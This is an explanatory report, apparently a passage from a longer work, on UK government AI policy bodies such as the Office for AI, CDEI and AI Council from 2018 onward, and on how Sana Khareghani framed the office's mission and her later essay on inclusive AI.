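The office and the CDEI were more closely connected by December 2021, when the CDEI published its roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem. "Assurance" means checking that an AI system works properly and follows the rules, for example through audits and certification. The CDEI set out what the UK would need for companies to offer these checks as products and services. AIhub's *AI Standards Hub* (2022) describes the roadmap as part of the National AI Strategy, so here the office had set the general direction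 and the CDEI had done the detailed work.

### The Lords call for better coordination

With this many bodies, it was hard to know who was in charge. The House of Lords Liaison Committee published "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency" on 18 December 2020. It approved of the range of bodies but wanted "more and better coordination", starting "at the top", according to UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report*. The committee recommended a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy, which would first commission a five-year strategy. That strategy should consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

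Amanda Solloway, the science minister at BEIS, told the October hearing that she had asked for a grid of responsibilities because "I was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". Gratton thought the office helped by giving colleagues across government a "focal point".

Dinenage argued that dividing the work between departments was a strength, because other departments might lose interest if one minister were responsible for AI. She cited a strategy for carers that she had worked on as a health minister, which was much better once seven departments had signed it. This is a reasonable argument against a single AI minister, but not against a Cabinet committee, which would also bring together ministers from several departments.

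The *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, February 2021) defended "shared responsibility" and said that any national strategy would consider governance up to the level of Cabinet committees. It pointed to one forum where the bodies met, a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations that included the office and the CDEI. The ICO was to chair a smaller group, which included the Turing Institute, to look at what training regulators needed. The Lords had wanted the training ready by July 2021 and the office to monitor who took it, but the government promised neither.

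The Lords also wanted the CDEI to publish national standards for ethical AI. More than three years after announcing the CDEI, the government said it was still considering what the body's functions should be, so the CDEI was poorly placed to lead the other advisers.

Clement-Jones returned to the subject in a debate on 25 May 2022. By then the government had published the strategy but declined to create the Cabinet committee. He called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" and paid tribute to the office, "in particular its outgoing director Sana Khareghani" (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2022). He still thought the government needed a way to coordinate AI policy and enforce its own guidance "at the highest level". The office had written a strategy for the whole government, but as a unit led by a deputy director, it could not make other departments follow it.

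### After 2022

In 2023 the office and the council moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the office later became part of the AI Policy Directorate. That April, members of the AI Council offered to support the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, according to its minutes. The council met for the last time on 21 June.

Carter reported in *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council* that the members' fixed terms of up to three years were coming to an end. That explains the timing better than the decision to close the council, since ministers could have appointed new members. At the final meeting, a director from the department said it also wanted more flexible advice on a wider range of technologies. The department invited the members to become individual advisers whom it could consult as needed. The AI Council's minutes record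 that the members wanted the new arrangement to provide "critical challenge". Separate advisers who answer the department's questions one at a time may find this harder than a council that could decide to write a Roadmap the government had not requested.

The CDEI remained in the same department and in February 2024 became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

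## How did Khareghani describe the office's mission?

Khareghani described the Office for AI's work as getting more people and organisations to use AI, and to use it responsibly. In her last months in the post, she made regulation a priority and argued that good rules would help AI spread. These statements are good evidence of the office's message but weak evidence of her own opinions, because a serving civil servant's public role is to explain government policy, not criticise it.

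Other people often spoke for the government about the AI Sector Deal. Khareghani attended the launch of the data trust findings in April 2019, but the government's comments in the Open Data Institute's announcement came from two ministers, Greg Clark and Margot James. In December 2018 Rannia Leontaridi had the slot on delivering the Deal at an industry seminar, according to Westminster eForum's *Next steps for UK artificial intelligence policy* (2018). Leontaridi and Gila Sacks, the office's directors at BEIS and DCMS, reviewed the Deal's progress at another seminar in November 2019, covered in Westminster eForum's *The UK's artificial intelligence sector* (2019). It is not surprising that they spoke, since both outranked Khareghani. As a result, the fullest reports of her own talks date from after September 2021, when the National AI Strategy had replaced the Deal as the office's main business.

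### "Responsible and innovative uptake"

The Office for AI described its mission in its 2021 magazine, *Algorithm*, as driving "responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies" so that the whole country would benefit from them. Fuzzy Labs, a technology company, had already used the same wording to describe the office in a blog post about the 2019 CogX festival.

The office's aim was "uptake", and the two adjectives described the kind of uptake it wanted. *Algorithm* put the share of companies and charities that had introduced AI at 27%, which left plenty of room for growth.

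"Innovative" mostly meant finding new users and uses for AI. AIhub reported that Khareghani said at the Alan Turing Institute's conference in March 2022 that she wanted to extend AI to fields that had been slower to adopt it, such as farming and energy. In July 2021 the office also arranged a workshop with techUK, the technology industry's trade association, to find out what was holding back adoption in fields including manufacturing, life sciences and telecommunications.

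The "responsible" part of the mission mostly meant giving advice. The procurement guidelines, for example, were meant to make public bodies both more willing to buy AI and more careful about it. According to the World Economic Forum, fellows from the Office for AI, Deloitte and Salesforce worked on them with its staff. Salesforce sells AI software, so a possible supplier helped write the advice for buyers.

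The mission statement leaves open what the office should do when the two adjectives conflict, for instance when the responsible decision is not to use AI at all. In March 2022, Khareghani argued that they need not conflict. She said the right governance allows AI to flourish, and rejected the idea that regulation would stifle innovation. She reasoned that people will use a tool more readily if they have some assurance that it works, is trustworthy and is legal.

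This argument is convincing where distrust keeps people from using AI, but less so where a rule forbids a profitable use or is expensive for a small company to follow. With such rules, the government has to choose between more uptake and more protection.

### The autumn 2021 talk

Khareghani described the office's plans in most detail at AI & Bots4Good, an online conference held by UKAuthority, which covers technology in the public sector. The government had just published the National AI Strategy. She said that setting out how the UK would govern AI was crucial for the next 12 months and beyond. Countries everywhere were having the same discussion, she said, and the EU had already put forward its rules, so it was "time for the UK to really find its national position".

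The government would do this in a white paper, a document that sets out proposed policy. Khareghani said it would take a "pro-innovation" position, so ministers had decided on their general approach before publishing the details. The government would also pilot the AI Standards Hub.

Within three months, the government was also to publish a plan for monitoring the strategy's delivery and a framework for its role in making data more available across the economy. Over the following six to 12 months, it would work with the Turing Institute to update the guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector.

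Some of these dates slipped. The timetable in *Algorithm* gives the white paper a deadline of late March 2022, six months after the strategy. In the week of that deadline, Khareghani told the Turing Institute's conference to expect it later in the year. The monitoring plan was probably the AI Action Plan, which the AI Council was still discussing in April 2022.

### The argument against a "master strategy"

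Khareghani told the conference that people often asked her why the government had so many strategies. The AI strategy had to fit with a National Data Strategy and an Innovation Strategy, among others. In her view, this was "much better than having a master strategy".

She argued that a focused strategy lets the government bring companies and universities together around a particular problem. Specialist teams in different departments can then handle the long-term questions in their own fields, instead of leaving them all to "one overworked department or minister". She cited the Industrial Strategy and its Grand Challenges as evidence that the approach worked. She could hardly have called the separate strategies a mistake, since they were already government policy, but her phrase "from my perspective" suggests that she may have believed the argument too.

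The point about specialists is a good one, because a unit of about 18 people could not have written sound policy on AI, data and innovation all at once. But the Industrial Strategy is an odd example, because it was itself something like a master strategy, with the Grand Challenges and sector deals under it. The claim that "we know that approach works" is also hard to support, because the government had published so little about how well the AI Sector Deal had performed.

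Several departments can share the work of a single strategy. A central body can set priorities and settle disputes while specialists handle the details, which is roughly what the House of Lords wanted from a Cabinet committee on AI.

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called in the office's own magazine for "an integrated strategy" to turn research into products, covering finance, manufacturing, supply chains and procurement. He also wanted the government to have an honest picture of which kinds of science the country had and lacked. He was writing about science in general and did not object to specialist strategies, but his reasoning applies to AI. A company with a good AI system also needs investors, computing power and customers, and different parts of government deal with each of these.

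The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, gives a more direct example in *Ensuring a whole of government approach to delivering UK AI opportunities*, which followed the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. It warned that separate policies on data use and copyright could undermine the government's aims for AI. Developers train AI systems on text and images that other people own, so a team of copyright specialists could do its job well and still produce rules that make the AI team's job much harder. Those rules might be right, since writers and artists have interests too, but someone with authority over both teams has to decide.

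The government has since moved some AI policy closer to the prime minister. Public Sector Executive's *UK puts AI at the heart of government with new taskforce* describes the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance. The government hopes to repeat the success of the Vaccines Taskforce, a focused team that answered directly to the prime minister. When Khareghani presented a choice between specialist teams and one overworked department, she did not include a specialist team backed by the prime minister.

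### Did the emphasis move from growth to governance?

Descriptions of the office's work in 2018 and 2019 focus mainly on growth and delivery. Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018) described the AI Council's purpose as guiding AI to "benefit the economy". In its one-year report on the Deal, the UK government made the office responsible for delivering commitments and the CDEI for advice on safe and ethical uses.

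Adoption was still the main theme in early 2021. On 3 March Khareghani briefed the Whitehall & Industry Group (WIG), a membership body for government and business, on the AI Council's Roadmap. WIG's *Virtual Live Briefing with Sana Khareghani* (2021) lists among its topics adoption by companies of all sizes and the aim of making the UK one of the best places "to live with, work with and develop AI". Later that month, on Scotland's AI Strategy's *Let's chat about AI Podcast*, she discussed AI strategies and AI more generally with Tabitha Goldstaub and Gillian Docherty, head of the Scottish innovation centre The Data Lab.

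By the autumn, regulation was the priority. There is little evidence, though, that Khareghani's emphasis had moved from growth to governance, because the descriptions from early 2021 are organisers' summaries of what an event would cover, written for audiences with a business interest in AI. Advance notices can also list the wrong speakers. techUK advertised Khareghani for a panel at London Tech Week in 2021, but the speakers listed with the recording include her deputy, Tim Cook, instead (techUK, 2021).

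There is also some evidence of an earlier interest in governance. CognitionX's *The CogX Podcast* (2019) lists Khareghani on a panel about a "Bill of Data Rights", with speakers from Privacy International and the Open Data Institute, among others. The panel's subject was how data affects individuals and society, which is very different from investment and doctoral places. The office's mission statement also included the word "responsible" by 2019.

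Economic growth remained a theme. The ministers who introduced *Algorithm* in 2021 praised AI for "driving substantial economic growth" before mentioning its safe and ethical adoption. At a session in March 2022, Khareghani was still talking about conversion courses and spreading AI beyond London and the South East. She also discussed an effort to improve understanding of intellectual property, and the session ended with news of an online map of the UK's AI companies, funders and universities.

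The government gave governance a larger place in the strategy than in the Deal, so it probably became a larger part of the office's work. It is unclear whether Khareghani's own priorities changed.

### Which risks did she name?

Khareghani said little about specific dangers in the two talks reported in detail. When she spoke of assurance, she implied that a tool might not work, might be untrustworthy or might break the law. She also treated the uneven spread of AI across regions and groups of people as a problem, and mentioned the conversion-course scholarships for underrepresented groups.

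Neither report mentions long-term or catastrophic risk, although it was part of the strategy she was presenting. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) has a short section called "The longer term". The timetable in the magazine *Algorithm* includes an action for the next 12 months to work with defence and national security bodies and leading researchers on how the public sector could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". That action comes directly after the plan to update the Turing Institute's guidance, which Khareghani did mention at AI & Bots4Good.

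Khareghani may not have mentioned the catastrophic risks, or the reporter may have left them out of a short article. Either might be because of the audience, since people who work on public sector technology have more use for guidance on ethics than for a plan involving the defence establishment. The omission is therefore weak evidence that she thought these risks unimportant, but it suggests that they were not a large part of the office's public message.

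### "AI for Everybody"

After leaving government, Khareghani wrote *Reimagining AI Futures*, a King's College London essay subtitled "AI for Everybody". In its introduction, the university describes the essay as being about "hidden consequences and worsening inequality". The essay is undated, but it discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seven months after she left the office.

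She begins with a line from the film *Jurassic Park* about scientists who were too busy asking whether they could do something to ask whether they should. She writes that developers should ask "Does the world need this?" before they design their next model. This goes further than the office's mission, in which more AI uptake was assumed to be desirable and only had to be responsible and innovative.

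Her first example is a system that sorts job applications. If the records used to train it include few women, it may learn to prefer men and so worsen an existing inequality. She wants developers to correct for this when they collect the data.

Her second concern is the divide between rich and poor countries. Governments in the Global South often have more urgent problems than AI, such as security, poverty and health. Their people also have less access to the digital platforms that produce training data. If a minority of the world's population designs the systems and supplies the data, she argues, AI will solve "the problems of the few rather than the many". The office's mission had promised benefits to everyone in the UK, but here she uses "everybody" to include people in other countries.

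The third concern is the environment. Large models use a lot of energy, and Khareghani wants developers to match the size of a system to the size of the problem.

Some of this had appeared in official publications, though in other people's words. In *Algorithm*, Joanna Shields, chief executive of BenevolentAI and a former Facebook executive, warned that AI must not "magnify, accelerate, or exacerbate inequality". Khareghani continued to make her argument about trust after the move. She writes that people will adopt AI only if they feel confident that it is safe and deals with problems they actually have, and that without this the benefits will be limited. She also makes a new criticism, writing that "we're not doing a good job" of explaining AI or of including civil society in deciding what to build. She holds government, industry and AI experts responsible for fixing this.

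The essay is weaker on what should happen when a company decides that the world does need its product and others disagree. Khareghani notes that technologists are moving faster than regulators and concludes that industry must keep thinking about ethics, which leaves much of the decision to the companies. The essay does not mention catastrophic risk either. It is slightly better evidence of her own priorities than the official talks, since she chose the examples herself, but it is still one short essay.

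London Tech Week's June 2026 speaker biography lists Khareghani as a professor of practice at King's College London, policy lead of the research programme Responsible AI UK, and chief strategy officer of Era4, which supplies lower-carbon computing capacity for AI.
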